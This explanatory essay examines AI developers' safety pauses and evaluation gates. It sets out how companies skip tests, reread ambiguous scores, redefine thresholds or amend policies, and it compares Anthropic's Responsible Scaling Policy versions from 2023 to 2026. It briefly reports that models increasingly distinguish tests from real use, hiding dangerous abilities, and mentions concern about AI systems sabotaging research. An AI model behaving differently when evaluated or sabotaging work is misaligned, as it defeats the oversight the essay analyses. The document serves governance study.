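# Pre-committed safety pauses and evaluation gates, and how they are bypassed

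## What pre-committed pauses and evaluation gates are, and the ways around them

A pre-committed safety pause is an AI developer's promise, usually made in a public document, to delay or stop work on a model if tests show that it has a stated dangerous ability before adequate safeguards exist. An evaluation gate is a test that a model must pass, or a finding that someone must make, before training or release can proceed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published policies built on these ideas by December 2025, nine of them with conditions for halting a release (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Such promises may not hold when a model approaches the stated level of ability, because the company that made the promise usually also runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the promise.

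### Models, evaluations and frameworks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, at or near the limit of what existing systems can do. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA's copy), sixteen companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Developers cannot reliably predict what such a model will be able to do, so they have to test it.

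A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for one ability that could lead to severe harm. Developers most often test for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Methods vary considerably. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested it on tasks involved in acquiring pathogens, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Evaluators also have to draw out the model's best performance, or the test will underestimate its abilities.

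A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links such tests to safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a framework sets out how the company decides that a system has reached a high-risk level and which assessments and safeguards then follow. That level, called the capability threshold, is a degree of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer accepts that it needs stronger safeguards. Some safeguards restrict use, such as filters that block questions about weapons. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter.

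An if-then commitment links a capability threshold to a safeguard. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or delay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal form in which danger and protection each have a numerical threshold. When an indicator of danger reaches its threshold, an indicator of protection must reach a matching one, and the company pauses development or deployment if protection falls short.

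### Where the idea came from

METR, then named ARC Evals, made the proposal in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) works through the example of a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon. The developer would have to ensure that users could not get that help and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not prevent users from getting the help, it could not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to lock down the existing weights as far as possible and train no more models of that kind until security improved.

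Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected disaster and people who thought the worry premature could both support a pause that would take effect only if tests found dangerous capabilities. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 essay, called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and offered it as a concrete alternative to vaguer calls for a halt. METR itself did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and did not want them to replace regulation.

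Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, the same month as METR's proposal. The British government encouraged other developers to publish their own before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a framework. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They reserved the right to change their approach, but promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them.

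### The six elements of a commitment

Suppose a developer called Northfield is about to finish a model named N-5. A year ago Northfield published the following (invented) promise.

> If a model can give a person with an ordinary science degree substantial help in making a known biological weapon, we will not release it until our safeguards have withstood a month of attack by outside testers. We will judge this ability by a 200-question test of laboratory knowledge. A model passes if it scores below 60 per cent. The chief executive decides, on the advice of a safety committee. The board may amend this policy and will publish its reasons. We may set the policy aside if a competitor releases an equally capable model without such safeguards, and will announce it if we do.

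The trigger is the condition meant to activate the promise, here the ability to help a weapon-maker. The measurement, the 200-question test, is only a stand-in for the trigger. A model might score 70 per cent from textbook knowledge and be of little use at a laboratory bench, while another might score 50 and still get a novice past the one step that usually goes wrong. The pass mark is also a ceiling, so N-5 passes by scoring low, which gives Northfield a reason not to try very hard to bring out the model's best performance. In METR's comparison, only seven of the twelve frameworks included an intention to bring out a model's full abilities. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave no company more than 25 per cent for letting third parties vet or shape its test protocols.

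The required action is to delay release until the safeguards are finished. If Northfield reaches the threshold with its safeguards ready, it can release on schedule without breaking its commitment. Real frameworks are often weaker on the required action than the number of their halting conditions suggests. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies wrote their pause commitments in phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which do not oblige them to pause.

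At Northfield, the chief executive has the final say and also answers for revenue. Executives typically have the final say at the real companies too, though OpenAI's framework allows its board to reverse a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says company frameworks "have weak teeth", partly because some of them don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

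The amendment rule governs changes to the promise itself. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had some provision for updates, and companies use these provisions. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

An escape clause is a provision, written in advance, that lets a developer set its commitment aside. Northfield's is easy to use, whereas METR's original version let a developer carry on only if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer also had to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. A company that invokes a clause like METR's on its stated terms has kept its commitment, but it has to make an admission that few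 companies would want to make.

### Ways around the promise

N-5 is now almost ready, but its safeguards need another two months, and a rival plans to launch in three weeks. Northfield has several options short of openly breaking its promise.

The company can avoid the measurement. If managers classify N-5 as a minor update of N-4, which passed last year, they can skip the test. They can also run it after the first customers have access, or on an early version that lacks the search tools and extra training of the finished product. Frameworks leave room for this. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at 10 per cent or lower on whether the company accounts for how later training and added tools can increase a model's abilities.

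Suppose Northfield does run the test, and N-5 answers 116 of the 200 questions correctly (58 per cent). If the questions are a fair sample of those the test-writers might have asked, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 65 per cent. The result is ambiguous, and the company reads it as a pass. The promise doesn't forbid this, because Northfield never specified who bears the burden of proof. Real developers have sometimes put the burden on themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) record in the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Ambiguity may also be getting harder to avoid. In the report's next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use,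 so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

Northfield might instead redefine the threshold. The crude way is to raise the pass mark from 60 to 75. A subtler way is to keep the mark but decide that the trigger covers only help beyond what rival models already provide. The test then covers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, instead of total risk. There is a real argument for this change, because holding back N-5 prevents little harm if a rival's model gives the same help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the related point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. But the rival can reason the same way about N-5, and then neither company delays. Stelling and colleagues found relative standards of this sort in several frameworks and noted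 that each company that lowers its own standard also lowers the baseline for the rest.

A waiver is formal permission to proceed in one case although the standard has not been met. It does not change the threshold, the test or the framework's text. Northfield's chief executive might sign a waiver allowing N-5 to go to 500 business customers for eight weeks while the outside testers finish their work. Some frameworks make a separate waiver unnecessary. OpenAI's, as METR quotes it, gives the chief executive or a delegate the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

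The company can also quietly substitute other measures for the delay. Nobody at Northfield declares that N-5 has reached the threshold. The launch slips by ten days, engineers make the filters stricter, and a few people watch the usage logs. These steps may well reduce the danger, but the month of outside attack never takes place, and nobody has to show that the substitutes protect the public as well as the promised measure would have. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, allowed quicker interim measures, but only if two named officers approved them and they gave the same assurance as the required safeguards.

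Finally, the board can amend or delete the promise. For example, a week before launch it changes "will not release" to "may consider delaying release", and the company then releases N-5 without violating the policy.

Some of these methods are easier to detect than others. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an amended public policy. A waiver leaves a signed document, but it may be private, and a skipped test may leave no record. Known cases therefore probably overstate the share of bypassing done by changing a policy's wording.

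### Telling revision from relaxation

Some amendments are improvements. METR wanted developers to experiment with these policies and revise them quickly, and it worried about evaluations that would constantly raise false alarms, but it asked that changes not be "rushed or opaque". Quiet relaxation means lowering the requirements of a commitment, in its text or in its application, without openly declaring that the commitment is being set aside. To distinguish it from legitimate revision, it helps to ask whether the company announced and explained the change, whether it acted before or after the trigger came near, whether new evidence supported the change, and whether the change lowered what the company had to do.

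One amendment at Northfield follows a laboratory trial, ten months before N-5, in which novices using a model with a score of 65 did no better than novices using a search engine. Northfield publishes the trial, replaces its quiz with supervised bench work, and keeps both the definition of the dangerous ability and the month of outside attack. More models may now get through the gate, but the requirement on the company is no weaker, because the old quiz was measuring the wrong thing. Another amendment fails all four tests. N-5 scores 63 on a Monday, and by Friday Northfield has posted a new version of the policy on its website with a pass mark of 75 and no note of the change.

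Most real cases fall in between. Anthropic relaxed its policy openly in version 3, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, published its reasoning at length. The fourth test shows whether the company relaxed anything, and the first shows whether it did so quietly. Timing and evidence help show whether the change was justified, and a company can do well on either one and badly on the other.

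Outsiders often cannot apply the tests with confidence, because only the developer may know when it first saw a worrying score. Stelling and colleagues argue that observers cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and reasons, and this matters most when the change comes close to a release decision. They add that the wording may not reflect practice, since a company can simplify its public document while tightening its internal process. But the Seoul signatories promised to explain changes, so an unexplained change falls short of that promise even if the change itself is sound.

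The absence of a pause is harder still to interpret. A pause takes effect only when a stated condition is met, so its absence may mean only that the condition never arose. If Northfield releases five models without delay, perhaps all five scored far below 60 per cent. Perhaps one scored 70 but its safeguards had already survived their month of attack, in which case the promise served its purpose without a pause. Or perhaps Northfield used one of the ways around the promise. To find out which, an outsider would need the scores and the dates when the models were tested, the safeguards were ready and the models were released.

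## Theory: why a promise to stop is hard to keep

Even if Northfield was sincere when it published its promise, a year later it could still have good reasons to break it. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when someone announces it may not be best when the time comes to carry it out.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a government that wants only what its citizens want can face this problem. In one of their examples, the government would rather that nobody built on a flood plain, and nobody would if everyone believed the government would never pay for dams. But once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, yet the result is worse than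 if the government had bound itself, for instance with a law against building there.

A two-period example shows why. The government sets a policy in each period, π₁ and π₂, and citizens make a decision in each, x₁ and x₂. Citizens choose x₁ before π₂ takes effect, but they base it partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled and considers only the later effects of π₂. A government that could bind itself in advance would also consider how π₂ affects x₁. Both would choose the same π₂ only if expectations don't affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ don't affect the outcome.

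Kydland and Prescott add that policymakers caught in this way need not be stupid or evil, and may be weighing the whole future correctly. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on conflict among citizens.

Much of the benefit of promising a safety pause also comes early. Because of Northfield's promise, cautious engineers take jobs there, legislators put off regulating it, and a rival publishes a similar policy. All of this happens before N-5 is ready, so holding the model back can't bring those benefits again, though breaking the promise may make people less willing to believe the next one. Northfield also has a problem that Kydland and Prescott's government doesn't, because it is a company and most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people.

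### A stop-or-continue model

A small model, with purely illustrative numbers, brings these pressures together. Stopping costs the developer C, mostly in lost sales and lost ground to rivals. Continuing costs it H, which is its own share of the expected harm. If others notice that it has broken its promise, it also pays a penalty R, perhaps in fines, resignations or lost customers. They notice with probability d. A developer that considers only its own costs stops only if

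C ≤ H + dR.

Suppose C is 100, H is 20 and R is 150. If Northfield breaks its promise openly, outsiders are certain to notice, so d is 1. It then loses 20 + 150 = 170 by continuing, which is more than the 100 it loses by stopping, so it stops. If it finds a less visible way around the promise and d falls to 0.3, it loses only 20 + 45 = 65 by continuing, so it goes ahead. With these numbers, Northfield stops only if the chance that outsiders notice is above about 53 per cent.

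The promise may still have been sincere. Suppose that a year earlier Northfield expected a delay to cost 40, partly because it assumed that its rivals would delay too. It would then have stopped even with little chance of getting caught, because 40 is less than 65. Since then, customers have signed contracts and a rival has set a launch date, so the cost has risen to 100 even though Northfield's values haven't changed. If Northfield bears a twentieth of the expected harm, an H of 20 means a total of 400, so the public would lose far more from the release than Northfield would from the delay.

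A developer can also get around its promise by lowering R. Suppose Northfield publicly amends its policy, with a long and reasonable explanation, and so reduces its loss from criticism from 150 to 60. Everyone notices the change, but Northfield now loses 80 by continuing, which is still less than 100. On this account, a developer under pressure will usually hide the breach or make it respectable rather than openly defy its own policy.

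Raising R as a remedy has two difficulties. First, somebody has to impose the penalty. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) studies rules with no outside enforcer, where people must want to carry out the punishment for a breach. Northfield's customers may have threatened to leave if it broke its word, but if N-5 is the best product on the market, leaving will hurt them too. Second, a higher penalty may deter developers from making a promise at all. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue that the penalty for going back on a strong commitment is a key reason why governments avoid making one. Developers' use of phrases like "may consider" fits that argument, though it would also fit companies that never intended to pause.

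Raising d may be more practical. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple, easily understood rules because any departure from them would be obvious. They also wanted the rules to be slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years. Such a delay would stop Northfield from amending its policy the week before a launch. It would also leave a badly chosen test in place for two years, which is a serious drawback when models change every few months.

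The model assumes that the developer knows its own costs and weighs them as a single decision-maker. In practice, H is a judgement made by people who rely on noisy tests and may want the launch to go ahead. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described such pressure on risk assessment.

### Repeated testing

Suppose a model must score below 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge to pass, and its true score is 52. It should fail, but each run of the test has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the model will pass a single run about 31 per cent of the time.

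Now suppose the company runs the test three times and uses the lowest reading. The model fails only if all three readings are 50 or above. The chance of that is 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 33 per cent, so the model passes about 67 per cent of the time. With five runs it passes about 84 per cent of the time, even though nobody has changed the limit or falsified a result.

A company can bias its evaluation results toward a pass without acting in bad faith. Engineers look harder for faults in a test when a model fails than when it passes, and they often find one, because tests do have faults. If they rerun the test only after a failure and stop at the first pass, the effect is the same as choosing the lowest reading. An outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell that there were others.

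Extra runs make the gate more accurate if the company commits in advance to averaging them. The average of three readings has a standard error of about 2.3 and falls below 50 only about 19 per cent of the time. These figures assume independent errors, but three runs on the same questions share any flaws in those questions. Choosing the lowest reading would then do less to help the model pass, and averaging would remove less of the error.

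The company could also require a reading low enough to rule out a true score of 50 with 95 per cent confidence, which means a reading below about 43.4. Our model would then pass a single test less than 2 per cent of the time. If the company tested it three times and used the lowest reading, it would still pass only about 5 per cent of the time. But a model with a true score of 48, which ought to pass, would fail a single test about 87 per cent of the time. A gate this strict would stop many acceptable models, and each unnecessary stop would give the company a reason to loosen it.

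### Drift without a decision

Organisations can also weaken a limit without anyone deciding to break it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, called one such process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the departure as normal, so the next one starts from an already weakened standard.

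Past releases without an accident are only weak evidence that the next one will be safe, but they are real evidence, which makes the staff's reasoning tempting. Suppose that Northfield releases five models before finishing their safety tests, and that each release carries a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident. There is a 77 per cent chance that none of the five will cause one. The staff could then cite five successes, although the sixth release would still carry the same 5 per cent risk.

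Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a similar drift in industry. He pictures work as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from the economic boundary, and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the workload boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and under these two pressures the variations add up to a steady migration towards the limit of safe operation.

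Several layers of protection can make the drift harder to see. If one layer fails and the others hold, the failure has no visible effect, so nobody learns of it. At Northfield, the testing team might skip a late round of tests because it expects the filters to catch misuse, while the filter team loosens its settings because the tests found little danger. Each decision is reasonable if the other layer is sound. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in different departments had made choices about things like loading, passenger numbers and schedules without seeing how those choices combined.

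Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from organisations that had accidents. It helps explain how drift leads to disaster but is a poor guide to how common drift is, because companies that drifted and were lucky, or that noticed and corrected themselves, don't appear in accident reports. For evaluation gates, his account still implies that widening the safety margin may not help for long, since people adapt and use up the extra room, and that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Laboratory games in which groups face a threshold but don't know exactly where it lies are relevant to the same idea.

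People may also make plans that assume a limit will be relaxed. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the situation of state-owned firms in socialist economies, which overspent because they expected the state to rescue them. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reviews the research that grew from his idea. One explanation is that a lender who has already funded a bad project may do better to put in a little more money than to lose everything, so the lender pays. Managers who know this take on more bad projects.

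A safety gate can weaken in the same way. If Northfield's engineers expect the chief executive to grant a waiver, they have little reason to start work on the safeguards early. The safeguards are then two months late when N-5 is ready, and a pause costs far more than it would have if everyone had expected the gate to hold. In the model's terms, expecting a waiver raises C, and the higher C makes the waiver look sensible. Someone who studies only the final decision will see a company facing a painful delay and miss that its earlier leniency helped cause the delay.

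### The case for flexibility

Developers should not necessarily bind themselves as tightly as they can, because a gate may fire by mistake or in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Lohmann, in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, asks how an institution can be flexible without "opening the back door to defections". In a 1992 model of central banking, she had proposed allowing exceptions but attaching a penalty to them. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little when a shock hits output. So the government keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. The penalty deters it from interfering in ordinary times, but in an extreme shock it would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way.

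An escape clause in a safety framework could work the same way. Suppose the scrutiny and embarrassment of invoking the clause would be a loss of 120 to Northfield. With H at 20, the total loss from continuing under the clause would be 140. Northfield would therefore accept a pause if the loss from pausing were 100, but use the clause if it were 200, for example because hospitals urgently needed N-5 to repair software that criminals were already attacking.

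But the clause is useful only if a company expects to lose more from a quiet breach than from using the clause. With a penalty R of 150 and a chance of discovery d of 0.3, the expected loss from a quiet breach is 45. Northfield would lose 120 by using the clause, so it will choose the breach unless the chance of discovery exceeds 80 per cent. METR's original escape clause, with its awkward admission to employees, the board and the state, has this problem wherever outsiders can see little of what a company does. Reducing the loss from using the clause would encourage companies to use it openly instead of breaching quietly, but they would also use it more often.

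How much freedom a commitment should leave depends on who knows what. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who wants to save but knows that temptation will come, and who expects to learn something later, such as how badly they need the money. When planning ahead, the person values spending c and saving k by θU(c) + W(k), where θ is the strength of the need. When the moment comes, they use θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, and so give the future too little weight. Without temptation, complete freedom would be best, and without new information, it would be best to fix everything in advance. The difficulty arises because only the tempted person knows how great the need is. If outsiders could verify it, a contract could specify what to do in each case.

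The best amount of freedom falls as temptation grows relative to how much needs can vary. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. People with the most urgent needs all save just the minimum, because more freedom would only let them overspend. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can also include wasteful penalties, even for people with the greatest need.

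If an AI company asks to proceed because it believes its model is safer than the test suggests, I think its case is stronger when outsiders can check the evidence.

 Published scores and independent testers reduce the private knowledge that justifies discretion in the first place.

Penalties also have limits. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) models a government that is too eager to spend and alone knows how urgent the spending is. Any penalty for breaking the rule also hurts the public. Under certain assumptions about how needs vary, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach, however small. If the available penalties are too weak to enforce the ideal limit, society should set a looser one, enforce it fully, and tighten it as stronger penalties become available.

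When penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, the best rule may be a fairly strict limit that the government breaks, and is penalized for breaking, in an exceptionally bad year. So although governments keep to their fiscal limits only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Halac and Yared cite, not all of those breaches are failures of design. But the argument requires the government to face the penalty each time, which a company that quietly relaxes its policy does not do. The argument also applies better to deficits than to disasters, because a country can repay a debt after a bad year, but nobody can undo the release of a stolen model's weights.

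A rigid rule does worse than discretion when the losses from needless stops exceed the losses from bad decisions to continue. Suppose that 80 per cent of a gate's alarms are false, and that each needless stop deprives the public of benefits worth 100. In the other 20 per cent of cases the danger is real, and continuing would do the public a net harm of 400. If the developer must always stop, the average loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the developer can decide, and it recognises every false alarm but wrongly continues in half of the dangerous cases, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 40, so discretion is better. If the harm were 1,000, the loss under discretion would be 100 and the rigid rule would be better. The case for a rigid rule is therefore strongest where the possible harm is very large, the test raises few false alarms, and the developer has strong reasons to misjudge.

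### What competition adds

Competition raises C, because a developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to those that continue. Rasmussen argued that, in industry generally, aggressive competition turns managers' attention to short-term financial survival and away from safety. For AI developers, the size of the loss depends on what the others do.

In the Northfield example, continuing quietly has an expected cost of 65. A pause costs Northfield 40 if its rival also stops, so in that case it stops. If the rival continues, a pause costs 100, so Northfield continues. A rival with the same costs would reason the same way, so both companies stopping is a stable outcome, and so is both continuing. Each would keep its promise if it were confident the other would, so a reliable way of checking on each other could be enough to make both stop.

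If each company lost 80 even in a joint pause, checking would not be enough. Each would continue regardless of what the other did, and only a larger H, a larger R or a better chance of detection would change its decision. A rival's release can also lower H by reducing the marginal risk of N-5. Northfield's share of the added harm might then fall from 20 to 5, making it even less attractive to stop alone.

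A promise to stop is also harder to keep when there are more rivals. Suppose that each rival is 90 per cent likely to stop, independently of the others, and that the cost of a pause to Northfield rises from 40 to 100 if even one of them continues. With four rivals, there is about a 66 per cent chance that all of them stop. The expected cost of a pause is then about 61, just below the 65 that continuing would cost, so Northfield stops. With six rivals, the expected cost rises to about 68, so Northfield continues, even though each rival is still 90 per cent likely to stop.

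## Policy texts compared: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, citing competition. The promise had been central to its Responsible Scaling Policy for more than two years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both describe the company's 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This wording implies a pause whenever the safeguards aren't ready. The table gives the main terms of each version.

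| Version | Commitment to delay | Escape clause | ASL-3 security | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Extreme emergency, after consulting governments | A list of specific controls | None, but a threshold for autonomous replication |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Same | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A standard to meet, with some attackers out of scope | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
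| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Same | Excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically faster scaling |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only if Anthropic leads, or if all close rivals are demonstrably safe | None needed, since the general promise is gone | Keep existing protections or improve on them | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
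| 3.1, April 2026 | Same, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Same | Same | Doubled pace of overall AI progress |
| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | Same | Same | Replacement of all research staff, or a doubled pace that seems likely to rise further |

The board must approve any change to the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose an amendment. The board then consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. There is no notice period, whereas Kydland and Prescott suggested two years for economic rules. Nobody outside the company's governing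 bodies has a say in the change.

### From fixed tests to arguments

Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to particular methods. The board approved evaluations in advance, and the policy specified that 1 per cent of compute should go to drawing out a model's best performance. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer between a model that passed and one that would be dangerous. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, arguing that predefined tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms.

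This was stricter in one respect, because the company now had to show that its model was well short of the danger. A developer with that burden of proof can't treat an ambiguous result as a pass, as Northfield could with its 58 per cent. But nobody fixed in advance how good the case had to be, and Anthropic's own executives judged it.

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and changed its autonomy test without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from all four to be minimal. It began tracking the missing techniques, but it dealt with the late evaluations by extending the interval between evaluations from three months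 to six. It also dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could yet calculate one with confidence.

Anthropic made these changes openly and for sensible reasons, but they also show how a company can loosen rules it has trouble keeping. A three-day delay is harmless and rushed testing is bad, but doubling the interval was a large response to such a short delay.

In October 2024, Anthropic also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to maintain and copy itself without human help. Reaching that threshold had automatically required stronger safeguards. After the change, it required only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the abilities it had first described needed ASL-3 protection.

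### The promise to define ASL-4 tests early

Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 evaluations, the tests for the next tier of safeguards, before it trained any model that needed ASL-3. The order mattered because a developer that writes a test while its models are far from the threshold has less reason to make the test easy, and it will already have a way to recognise the next level of danger when it reaches the current one.

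In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" such a commitment. It argued that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels, since a model might be close to the threshold for biological weapons and far from the one for AI research. Anthropic said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

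That argument is reasonable, and in the same version Anthropic did describe two dangers that would call for more than ASL-3: substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and a dramatic acceleration of AI development. But a promise to reconsider the list doesn't oblige Anthropic to devise tests for those dangers, which is harder than describing them. Less than two months after that version, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

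Anthropic also disclosed the change unevenly. Its policy web page called version 2.1 a set of "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but left out the promise it replaced. Readers had to open the changelog to learn of that promise. The change counts as a relaxation because it came close to the trigger, rested on no new evidence about danger and lowered what the company had to do.

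### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing its models' weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders explicitly outside its scope were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised, for instance by recruiting or threatening them. On 14 May, Anthropic released version 2.2 of the policy, which put all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders outside the standard's scope. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3.

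Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It said the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters on almost any question, than through theft, and few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. In AI research, the company was worried mainly about sabotage by its own systems, which doesn't require theft.

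The weak point in this reasoning is that one theft can lead to mass use if the thief publishes the weights. Anthropic couldn't recall the published copies the way it could patch a jailbreak. Having few capable thieves makes such a theft less likely but no less serious.

Anthropic announced the amendment openly and published a marked-up comparison with the old text, although it called the change a minor revision to a footnote. The timing is much harder to defend, because the company narrowed the standard just over a week before having to meet it and cited no new trial or incident to explain why it found the argument persuasive only then. Outsiders can't tell whether ASL-3 would have been ready under the old wording.

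### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The measures that would keep catastrophic risk low are now mostly recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

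Earlier versions already allowed for this. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a hostile state, after consulting governments. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the United States government to regulate. This was close to METR's original escape clause, which required a similarly awkward admission.

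Previously, Anthropic had to delay unless it could invoke an exception. Version 3.0 requires a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

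Suppose Northfield adopts these terms, and N-5 is highly capable but its safeguards are unfinished. Northfield must wait if no rival is close behind, or if it has two close rivals and both are demonstrably careful. It has no obligation to delay if one is careful and the other reckless, or if it can't tell which situation it is in. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know.

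The promise to match careful rivals fits the earlier result that two companies may both stop if each is confident the other will. It gives each company a reason to make its precautions visible. But without a way to check those precautions, the "strong evidence" it requires will rarely exist, so the promise will rarely apply.

Anthropic relaxed its policy openly, but it justified the change with an argument about incentives and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Changing a rule before a crisis is usually better than during one. But the old escape clause already covered much of the problem, so the main practical effect of the rewrite was to let Anthropic continue without first establishing that a rival was being reckless.

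After readers raised questions, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it might also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic said it had always been free to do so. Any developer is free to pause, with or without a policy, so the addition describes Anthropic's intentions but doesn't bind it.

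### Roadmaps and risk reports in place of the pause

Version 3.0 introduced two public documents to serve some of the purposes that the pause had served. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and says it will grade its progress on them in public. It may change them, though it says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because it has failed to reach it.

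By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but launching a project is a modest achievement, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. If the company misses a goal, it has to report the failure but does not have to delay any model.

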